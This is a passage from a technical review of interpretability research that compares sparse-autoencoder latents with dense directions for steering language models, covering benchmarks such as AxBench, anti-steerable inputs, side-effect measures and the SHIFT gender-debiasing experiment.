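Stability is also not evidence that an atom is a variable the network uses. The training objective consistently favours some errors, so every run can make them. Absorption, for example, may give every dictionary the same atom mixing "short" with "starts with S". Leask and colleagues give another example, using shapes that have one of three colours and one of three forms. A small SAE learns six latents, such as "blue" and "square", and uses two for each shape. A larger one can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one for each shape. Every large run may therefore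 learn "blue square", even though "blue" and "square" are separate features in the data.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first and found signs that one atom can combine several features. A GPT-2 atom for "Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. Adding that atom to make the model talk about Einstein could therefore also make it talk about Germany. Retraining at the same size wouldn't reveal this problem, but training at a different size might.

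Matching also compares only the latents' directions or, at most, the tokens on which they are active. Lim and colleagues note that their matched latents respond to the same inputs but may play different causal roles, which only interventions could test. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, longer training raises the agreement between atoms, while agreement in activity and in function lags behind. The masking experiment on GPT-2 shows that stable latents *as a group* carry information the model needs, but not that changing one of them changes only one thing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that dictionaries with frozen random parts can do about as well as fully trained ones on some editing tests.

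## Steering benchmarks: how well each kind of direction changes the target

Steering benchmarks compare atoms and dense directions on the same concepts. On the largest, AxBench, SAE latents did worse than difference-in-means directions, and both did far worse than prompting for the concept. Later studies got much higher scores from SAEs by choosing the latents differently, although part of the gain comes from changes in the test. Dense directions are also a fairly weak baseline, because they often push the model the wrong way.

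### How often a dense direction backfires

Early demonstrations of steering reported average effects, which can hide failures on individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. They computed vectors in the same way as Panickssery and colleagues, for 40 datasets of two-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. They then steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on held-out questions from the same datasets and recorded

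$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the token for the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the token for the other answer. If $m$ falls as the strength rises, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, and Tan and colleagues call the question *anti-steerable*. In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

The answer format explains some of these failures. Steering worked better when the target answer had one particular letter, "A" or "B", and the letter varied by dataset. This happened even though the behaviour appeared equally often under each letter in the training data, which should have kept the vector from encoding the letters.

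This can make half the questions anti-steerable. Suppose that a vector raises the target answer by 1 and also raises "A" relative to "B" by 1.5. Then $m$ changes by $+2.5$ when the target answer is "A" and by $-0.5$ when it is "B". If each letter is the target equally often, the average effect is 1, but $m$ falls on half the questions. This fits the two clusters that Tan and colleagues often saw in the least steerable datasets.

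In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B with 36 datasets and seven ways of writing the training prompts. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% for individual datasets. These percentages count even tiny movements, and a vector with no consistent effect would score about 50%, so the worst vectors are probably useless rather than reliably reversed.

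### What predicts a good steering vector

The steering vector $v$ is the mean of the activation differences $\delta_i$ from the training pairs. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way on datasets where the $\delta_i$ pointed in nearly the same direction as $v$.

Part of the link with effect size is built into the method. Suppose that every $\delta_i$ has length one and that two of them have an average cosine of $c$. With many pairs,

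$$\lVert v\rVert \approx \sqrt{c}, \qquad \text{average } \cos(\delta_i, v) \approx \sqrt{c}.$$

The vector $v$ is therefore longer when the differences agree more. Braun and colleagues mostly added $v$ at strength 1 without rescaling it, so datasets with more agreement also got a larger push. The fraction of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence, because for small pushes it depends only on the direction of $v$.

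*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis, also examines how many pairs a stable vector needs. For most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs brought this above 0.95. The vectors for more steerable datasets settled faster. The simple model predicts this too, since a vector from $n$ pairs has a cosine of about

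$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1-c}{nc}}}$$

with the vector from unlimited data. At $n = 100$, this is 0.985 for $c = 0.25$ and 0.92 for $c = 0.05$. Fast convergence is therefore mostly another sign of the same agreement. More data would make the second vector more stable, but the individual differences would still have an average cosine of only about 0.22 with it. A vector can be reproducible and still fail on many inputs.

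*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the size of the mean activation difference did not predict steering success across 50 behaviours. This seems to conflict with Braun's thesis, where the more steerable datasets had larger differences. But the 50-behaviour study scored how strongly the steered text expressed a trait, not how much steering had increased it, so a model that was already polite would score well on politeness even if the steering vector had no effect.

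The size of the difference also does not reflect how much the activations vary within each group. Two groups whose means are 4 apart hardly overlap if the typical spread is 1, but overlap heavily if it is 8. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two group means and divided the distance between the means by the typical spread. This ratio did predict steering success.

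### What carries over when the prompt changes

Tan and colleagues also tested steering under a distribution shift. They computed vectors with ordinary prompts, then applied them when the system prompt or user message included an instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the altered ones, but the average effect was smaller, particularly for Qwen.

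The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a limitation, since people usually want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do. The shift was also fairly mild, because the instructions changed but the questions still came from the same datasets and had two possible answers.

Braun and colleagues varied the training prompts, adding instructions or five worked examples to some, but kept the test prompts in the same plain format. All seven types of vector worked about equally well on average, even though two vectors built from the same questions could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.07.

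If two such vectors share only the target direction, and in equal proportion, a cosine of 0.07 between them means that each has a cosine of about 0.26 with that direction. The other 93% of each vector's squared length then lies in other directions. This would fit the earlier account of a difference in means as a mixture of features. Alternatively, several distinct directions may influence the same answers. In either case, a vector's success with a new prompt format doesn't show that it represents only the target.

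### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on open-ended text, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the automatically written labels of latents in Gemma Scope, so each concept already had an SAE latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 short examples, half of them positive.

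To test a method, they steered the model while it answered ten general instructions per concept. Five of these served to choose the best of 14 strengths, and the other five gave the score. A language model judged each answer on whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction and whether it was fluent, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

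$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero.

For example, suppose the concept is baseball and the instruction asks for advice on a job interview. An answer that incorporates baseball fully but somewhat awkwardly might get 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions baseball gets 0 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, so its overall score is 0. The ordinary average would be 1.33 in both cases.

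The table gives steering scores by layer, along with how well each method detected the concept in text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Steering average | Detection average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
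| LoRA finetuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | not tested |
| Rank-one finetuning | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen by detection | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

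LoRA finetuning trains small additions to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues introduced the rank-one method, which trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely when added to the activations. The vector needs no dictionary, so it also counts as a dense direction. The best dense direction on this benchmark therefore scored more than three times as high as the SAE latents.

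The gap between SAE latents and the difference in means is much smaller, and most of it came from the earlier layer of each model. Non-zero scores range from 1 to 2, so an average of 0.165 means that only 8% to 17% of the SAE-steered answers scored above zero. The range is 12% to 24% for the difference in means and 45% to 89% for prompting.

The training data may even have put the difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the negative ones were Gemma's answers, so the vector for "baseball" could also contain the difference between the two models' styles. The negatives were the same for every concept, so subtracting the average vector over all concepts, as Xenos and colleagues do, should remove much of this style difference.

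Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic SAE labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, which probably lowered the SAE scores. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version without instruction tuning.

The benchmark tests methods on new instructions, but it doesn't score any method separately on familiar inputs and on an unfamiliar kind of text. The results therefore can't show whether sparse or dense directions lose less of their effect when the inputs change.

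### Latents that detect and latents that produce

A direction that detects a concept well can still steer poorly, whether or not it comes from a sparse dictionary. Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference in means but steered less than half as well.

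Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure detection and production separately. For each latent, they multiply the atom by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The *input score* is the fraction of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. The *output score* comes from an intervention. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly raise the latent. For the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, they then compute

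$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p ,$$

where $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ caused by the intervention.

One latent in layer 8, active on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair". Steering with it produces a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High input scores mostly occurred in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few latents had both.

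Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with a high enough output score:

| Layer | Score in AxBench | Rerun, all latents | Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | Rerun, output score at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.338 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.454 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the filtered scores with the original AxBench scores. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered rerun, filtering raises scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

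They suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because of different instructions or an unstable judge (they used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Another likely reason is that they averaged each of the three ratings over a concept's test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues describe a harmonic mean for each answer. If one answer gets 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, scoring each answer separately gives an average of 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score, so their SAE results aren't directly comparable with the published scores for the difference in means or rank-one finetuning.

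The filter also drops any concept whose latent has a low output score, instead of finding a better latent for it. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method to steer, especially since the output score favours concepts that correspond to specific words. A fair comparison would recompute the scores for dense directions on only the remaining concepts. The filter identifies latents that steer well, which is more useful to someone browsing a dictionary than to someone who needs to steer a particular concept.

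### Better labels or a better dictionary?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got SAE scores close to the LoRA result by replacing the latents' labels with Stack Exchange tags. They used posts from eleven forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each latent's activation frequency in a post predicted each tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score above 0.001, then took the 50 best matches per forum.

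The steering method clamped each latent, at a strength chosen for that latent, while Gemma 2 9B followed general instructions. Latents from several forums performed about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The method also worked on layer 17 and on four forums, none of which had been used to tune it.

The latents came from forum posts and the steering test used general instructions, so these edits worked on a different kind of text. This is better evidence of transfer than a random split of one dataset would be. But there was no matching test on forum questions, so it's unclear how much the change of setting reduced the edits' effect. Cross-validation kept the instructions used to choose the strengths separate from those used for testing, but both sets came from the same source.

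Several results help separate the effect of the labels from that of the latents:

- Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, even though it uses no dictionary. "Baseball" is probably easier to work into an answer than a typical automatic label.
- The gap between SAE steering and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed. Easier labels alone wouldn't obviously do this, so the latents probably matched their new labels better.
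- When both groups kept their original automatic labels, the selected latents steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter. Some of the gain therefore came from choosing better latents.

Tuning the strength for each latent probably explains less of the gain than Jørgensen and Hansen's description of AxBench suggests. They describe it as using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose the strength. Greater sparsity and the output score each had only a modest effect.

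None of these comparisons isolates the dictionary's contribution. That would require steering toward the same topics with a difference-in-means direction computed from the same tagged posts, with its strength tuned in the same way. The LoRA scores come from other concepts with harder labels, so they can't replace this control. The selection also started from the 50 tags that best matched a latent, so the results show that a dictionary contains many good steering directions, but not how often it contains one for a topic chosen in advance.

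The need for labels also weakens the usual argument for SAEs, which is that they find directions without labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen learned the atoms without labels but needed many labelled posts to choose among them, and anyone with those labels could also compute a dense direction.

### Statistical association and steering effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why choosing latents by association can fail. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changes the probability, but zeroing the one ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it's an illustration rather than a typical case.

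A direction can predict the output without affecting it. Suppose that two coordinates of the activation always have the same value, but the model's later layers read only the second. A linear probe on the first coordinate will predict the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but pushing only that coordinate will have no effect on the output.

What an experimenter needs is the effect of the edit itself. For an edit $\Delta(h)$ and an output $F(h)$, such as the log-probability of an answer, the effect of a small push is approximately

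$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\right] .$$

This measures how steeply the output changes in the direction of the edit, averaged over prompts. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt and doesn't require steering the model.

Guo and colleagues prove that observed activations and outputs generally can't determine this effect. If an edit leaves the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, one can add a linear term to $F$ that is zero on all the observed data but changes the effect of the edit by any amount. Correlations, probes and differences in means would all stay the same. They also find that steering edits lie almost entirely outside that space, but this is less informative because each group contained at most eleven prompts, whose activation differences can span at most ten of the thousands of dimensions.

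The measurements on real models are more convincing. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For latents selected by a statistical method, the estimated effect of a small push was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope. This gradient-based estimate closely matched the effect they measured when they pushed the latents.

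Gradients predicted the direction of the change from zeroing a single latent in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for probes. The probes scored below chance because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. They read only the last token, and many of the latents were active only on earlier tokens.

Gradients also helped select latents. In each of 28 groups of candidates, the best latent was the one with the largest steering effect at a push equal to its maximum observed value. The gradient-based score ranked this latent first in 16 groups, the original selection statistic in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. But at five times that push, the actual effect usually differed from the gradient-based estimate by more than half. Open-ended steering may need large pushes, so a gradient won't always find the best latent for a benchmark like AxBench.

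These tests used held-out prompts for the same tasks, so they don't show whether a latent chosen by its gradient on country capitals would also work in conversation. The warning about association also applies to a difference in means, which, like an SAE, is computed from observed activations alone.

### Dense vectors cleaned with a dictionary

Some methods use the dictionary to improve a dense vector instead of steering with a single atom. SDCV, introduced in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), keeps only the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples. It sets the others to zero, rebuilds the activations, adds back the reconstruction error and computes the steering vector from the result.

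Decoding is linear, so for a difference in means this simply shortens a sum:

$$v' = \sum_{j \in I_k} \Delta z_j\, w_j + \Delta\varepsilon .$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of latents kept, $\Delta z_j$ is the difference in the average value of latent $j$, and $\Delta\varepsilon$ is the difference in the average reconstruction error. The original vector has the same form, with the sum running over all latents.

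The method therefore keeps only the largest differences, which may reduce random noise but won't remove a strong confound. If the French examples came mostly from recipe sites, the food latent would have one of the largest differences and stay in the vector.

Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts each. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the behaviour. They conclude that their method generally improves both differences in means and linear probes, but this compares the best of four values of $k$ for each behaviour with a single baseline. Averaging over the six behaviours at each fixed $k$ gives a weaker result:

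| Vector | Original | $k$ = 1,000 | $k$ = 2,000 | $k$ = 5,000 | $k$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

Cleaning improved the difference-in-means direction by 2 to 4 percentage points at three of the four settings, but made the linear probe worse at all four. With 50 prompts, one answer changes the rate for a behaviour by 2 percentage points, so even the improvement is uncertain.

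Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses latents by how often they are active rather than by their average values. If latent $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ in the target text and $q_i$ in the starting text, its score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$j_i = H\left(\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_i) - \frac{1}{2}H(q_i),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The score measures how much knowing whether the latent is active helps to tell the two kinds of text apart. A latent that goes from 0% to 5% scores about 14 times as high as one that goes from 50% to 55%, although the difference is 5 points in both cases.

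The method then estimates how adding a vector would change these probabilities, using only the SAE's encoder and decoder. It builds the vector one latent at a time, each time adding the latent that brings the text closest to the target. It skips latents that would move the probabilities too far from those of general text. Because the estimate passes the whole vector through the encoder, it accounts for overlap between atoms, unlike a ranking that scores each latent separately.

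Morise tested this on a task where the model writes a question about a given topic, and steering has to determine the type of question, such as one about causes or about alternatives. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method produced the right type more than 90% of the time for four of the seven types, compared with about 14% for random guessing, and it beat SDCV on six. On Gemma 2 9B, it beat SDCV on most types and a prompt on five.

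This is the strongest of these results for hybrid vectors, but the baselines were SDCV and a prompt rather than an ordinary difference in means. The vectors came from at least 10,000 examples of each type. The 200 test topics came from another part of the same dataset, so Morise shows that the vectors work on new topics for one narrow task. The estimated changes do not account for the model's later layers, so Guo and colleagues' concern about association and effect still applies.

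### Mathematical reasoning and output formats

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reports a case in which a single SAE latent did better than a difference in means at making Gemma 2 models solve arithmetic word problems step by step. The dense vector was the difference in mean activations with and without eight worked examples in the prompt, so it may include other effects of a long prompt. For the sparse edit, Xie looked for latents that were often among the most active with the worked examples but not without them.

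A constant push with the chosen latent tended to make the model repeat a word. Xie therefore reduced the strength at each generated token $t$:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k .$$

With this schedule, the latent outperformed the difference in means on the mathematical benchmarks. On tests of instruction following, where Xie kept the strength constant, the two methods performed about equally well overall.

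Results varied more across individual formats. Steering with the difference in means produced valid JSON in 97.6% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the best of three SAE latents and 67.1% for just adding the word "JSON" to the prompt. For lowercase text, the difference in means reached 95.6% and two latents reached 91.1% and 92.2%, although the latents' published labels had no obvious connection with lowercase. A single latent may be too narrow for a format like JSON, which involves several features.

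Xie ran each experiment once. Each dataset was split into training and test questions, so the mathematical result covers only new problems of the same kind. The schedule also makes it harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the dictionary. The steering strength starts at 400 or 600 and falls to about 1 after eight or nine tokens, and Xie finds that this steering acts much like adding a guiding word to the prompt. A dense vector could follow the same schedule and might benefit just as much.

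## Side effects, targeted edits and controls with random dictionaries

An edit can have its intended effect and still change behaviour it should have left alone, or stop working when the inputs change. The steering benchmarks measure little of either problem. Studies that do measure them provide some support for sparse dictionaries, mostly from a classifier that had learned to rely on gender. Removing gender-related latents made it far more accurate on people for whom gender predicted the wrong answer. The controls are less favourable to learned dictionaries. Dictionaries whose atoms stay fairly close to random directions match trained ones on a test of factual edits, and optimised edits to a few dozen of a model's own neurons can outperform dense vectors without a learned dictionary.

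### The same autoencoder with and without a sparse penalty

Most comparisons of sparse and dense edits vary more than sparsity, because an SAE also adds an encoder, extra dimensions and a reconstruction error. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, isolated sparsity by training pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the penalty on the code. One in each pair had the usual L1 penalty, $\sum_i |z_i|$, and the other had an L2 penalty, $\sum_i z_i^2$. Unlike the L1 penalty, the L2 penalty doesn't favour codes with few active latents. For example, the codes $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ both have an L2 penalty of about 1, but their L1 penalties are 1 and about 1.4.

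The task was to find a path through a small grid with walls, written out as text. Steering had to make the path short, long or safe, where a safe path passes few cells next to walls. The method edited attention queries (the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head reads from) rather than the residual stream. Each head in one middle layer had its own autoencoder with 256 or 512 latents.

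For each class $k$ of path, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas averaged the codes of example paths to get a prototype $c_k$. To steer toward a target class $T$, they changed the code $z$ in small steps to increase the logarithm of

$$P_T = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - c_T\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z - c_j\rVert^2}} .$$

The gradient of $\log P_T$ turns out to be

$$2\sum_j P_j\,(c_T - c_j),$$

so every step moves the code along a weighted mix of differences in means, computed on codes instead of activations. The method is closer to ordinary dense steering than it looks. Its main novelty is that the weights change as the code moves, which shrinks the steps as the target gets closer.

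*Non-target drift* measures side effects by how much the normalised distance to the other classes' prototypes changes between the first and last steps. The L1 autoencoder drifted less than the L2 version in all three language models and for all three targets, while getting about as close to the target. The gap was widest at the stronger of two penalty settings, where the L2 version drifted up to 4.9 times as much.

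This is direct evidence that sparsity helps, but the measure has two weaknesses. Some of the drift is intended, because the objective rewards moving away from the other prototypes, and a path that becomes shorter should become less like a long one. The distances are also measured between codes, so they don't show whether the model's output changed less.

Averaged over the three models and three targets, steering with the L1 autoencoder succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the same optimisation applied directly to the dense queries. The share of invalid paths, such as those that run into a wall, was 38.8% with the autoencoder and 42.5% without it. Invalid paths are a side effect on the output, so the sparse version seems to cause slightly fewer side effects. However, this comparison no longer isolates the effect of the L1 penalty, because the dense version has no autoencoder.

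A dense method reduced side effects much more. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero if nothing changes, at most 0.69) to measure how far each method moved next-token probabilities on TruthfulQA. On a Qwen model, the divergence averaged 0.107 for the steering method of Panickssery and colleagues and 0.002 for optimising the dense queries. Optimising the queries also scored higher on truthfulness and informativeness, at 0.741 compared with 0.691. Where and how an experimenter edits can therefore matter far more than whether the code is sparse.

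### Matching strength, layer and output change

These differences make it easy to credit sparsity with effects that have other causes. When Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas edited the same layer through its queries and through the residual stream, the residual edit disturbed later layers 10 to 100 times as much. If a paper compares a sparse query edit with a dense residual edit, most of the difference in side effects may come from the location of the edit.

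The choice of layer can change which method performs better. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared sparse edits with a dense baseline on Gemma 2 9B and found that an apparent advantage for sparse edits reversed once the baseline acted at the same layer.

Strength needs matching too, and equal coefficients don't achieve this. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, instead gave every method the same budget of output change. If $p_\alpha$ is the next-token distribution under steering at strength $\alpha$, the cost of an edit is

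$$D(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_0 \,\Vert\, p_\alpha\right)\right],$$

where the KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. They found the $\alpha$ at which each method reached 0.05 nats per token, separately for each task, training run and steering direction, and only then compared the effects on the target. They did this calibration on development data and repeated the comparison at budgets of 0.01 and 0.10. For small pushes the cost grows with $\alpha^2$, so going from the lowest budget to the middle one takes roughly 2.2 times the strength.

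Kaneko and colleagues passed the model's activations through the sparse dictionary at every layer, which changed the output even before any steering. They therefore measured both the benefits and the side effects of steering relative to this altered model without steering, and reported the damage from reconstruction separately. Otherwise, a dictionary that reconstructs badly could look like one that steers badly.

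S2S, the method being tested, trains the sparse code at each layer to predict the sparse code at the next. At the middle budget, it had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. For the same total change in output, steering Gemma 2 2B toward positive or negative text moved a sentiment classifier's probability by 0.213 on average with S2S, about a third more than the 0.161 with an ordinary SAE.

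Dictionaries evidently differ in how efficiently they steer, but the main comparison includes only sparse methods and doesn't test single latents. Kaneko and colleagues added a vector $\alpha v$ to the code, where $v$ is the difference in mean codes between positive and negative examples. For an ordinary SAE, this amounts to adding the difference in mean activations, minus the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The ordinary SAE is therefore close to a dense baseline run through lossy reconstructions.

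Kaneko and colleagues also point out that equal KL doesn't mean equal specificity. Suppose two edits both have a KL of 0.05 nats and make the text equally cheerful. The rest of the KL may come from changes in word choice for one edit and a change of subject for the other. Matching the total KL limits side effects, but it's still necessary to measure which ones occur.

### Predicting side effects before steering

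If side effects vary between latents, predicting them could help an experimenter avoid the worst latents without testing every one. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to do this using statistics available before any intervention. These included how crowded the dictionary is around a latent's atom, which other latents tend to be active with that latent, and how strongly the atom directly affects next-token scores.

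A linear approximation explains why such statistics might work. If $u_j$ is the value of a latent $j$ in a dictionary at a later layer, adding $\alpha w_i$ changes it by about

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla u_j^\top w_i .$$

Intervening along an atom that overlaps with the gradients of many later latents will change many of those latents. This seems more likely for atoms in crowded regions of the dictionary and for atoms whose latents are often active with others.

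For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan added the atom at strength 1 to the last token and measured two things. The first was consistency, the average cosine between the change in next-token scores on one text and the mean change over all texts. The second was how many latents in the later dictionary changed by more than 0.05. Duan then fitted a linear model to predict each measure and tested it on latents left out of the fit. The rank correlations in the table exclude predictors based on how strongly a latent is normally active:

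| Model | Predicting consistency | Predicting number of later latents changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These correlations are good enough to help with a shortlist, but even 0.6 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The best single predictor of side effects was crowding in GPT-2, but the direct effect on next-token scores in Pythia and Llama. An experimenter would probably have to refit the prediction for each new dictionary.

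In a more practical test, Duan ranked new latents by predicted cleanliness and compared the two ends of the ranking on fresh text. Consistency in this test ignores the sign of the cosine, so a text on which the effect reverses still counts as consistent. In Gemma, the statistics could not predict this version of the measure (a rank correlation of 0.03). For side effects, the table gives the number of later latents changed per unit of change in the next-token scores:

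| Model | Consistency, cleanest | Consistency, messiest | Side effects, cleanest | Side effects, messiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved significantly on both measures. Pythia improved on consistency, and Gemma and Llama improved on side effects. Gemma's side effects fell by only 4%, and a slight difference in the size of the edits' effects may have contributed. Llama's 26% reduction is more convincing because the two groups had almost equal effects on the output.

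The low consistency in the two larger models is also worrying. The average cosine was only about 0.2 even with the sign ignored, so adding the same atom changed the next-token scores in largely different directions on different texts. However, the atoms were added at strength 1, which is very weak. Xie started at strengths of 400 or 600 on Gemma 2, and effects at strength 1 may not carry over to that range. Even in GPT-2, the reduction in side effects from choosing better latents shrank when Duan doubled the strength.

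The count of changed latents has a similar problem to non-target drift. Raising "written in French" at one layer should raise French-related latents at a later one, but the count includes those changes as side effects. The count also can't be used to compare latents with dense directions, because Duan tested only latents.

Lim and colleagues found that atoms in crowded regions were more likely to reappear in another training run, but in Duan's experiments, crowded atoms had more side effects in GPT-2 and less consistent effects in Pythia. Choosing latents for seed stability might therefore mean choosing some that steer less cleanly, though the two studies used different dictionaries.

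### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

All of these studies measured side effects on the same kind of text that they used to build their edits. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) more directly tests the main hope for sparse dictionaries, that an edit to the right features will still work when the correlations between them change. The test uses a classification task, not generated text, but it closely resembles the example of French text and recipes.

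Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The training set included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and the classifier could rely on either. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that used only gender would be right about just the male professors and female nurses, which make up half the test set.

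Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the important ones.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same training data with those latents still at zero.

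For the first step, Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate how zeroing each latent would change the classifier's loss, an approach that Guo and colleagues later tested on other tasks. To make the estimate more accurate, Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the latent's actual value and zero. This gave 67 important latents. They examined the text on which each was active and the tokens it promoted, and judged 55 to be irrelevant, many of which responded to gendered pronouns or names. The latents they kept included one active on "RN" and "nurse".

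The results are percentages on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means that it no longer relies on gender:

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
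| 55 latents removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 latents removed, chosen by hand (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

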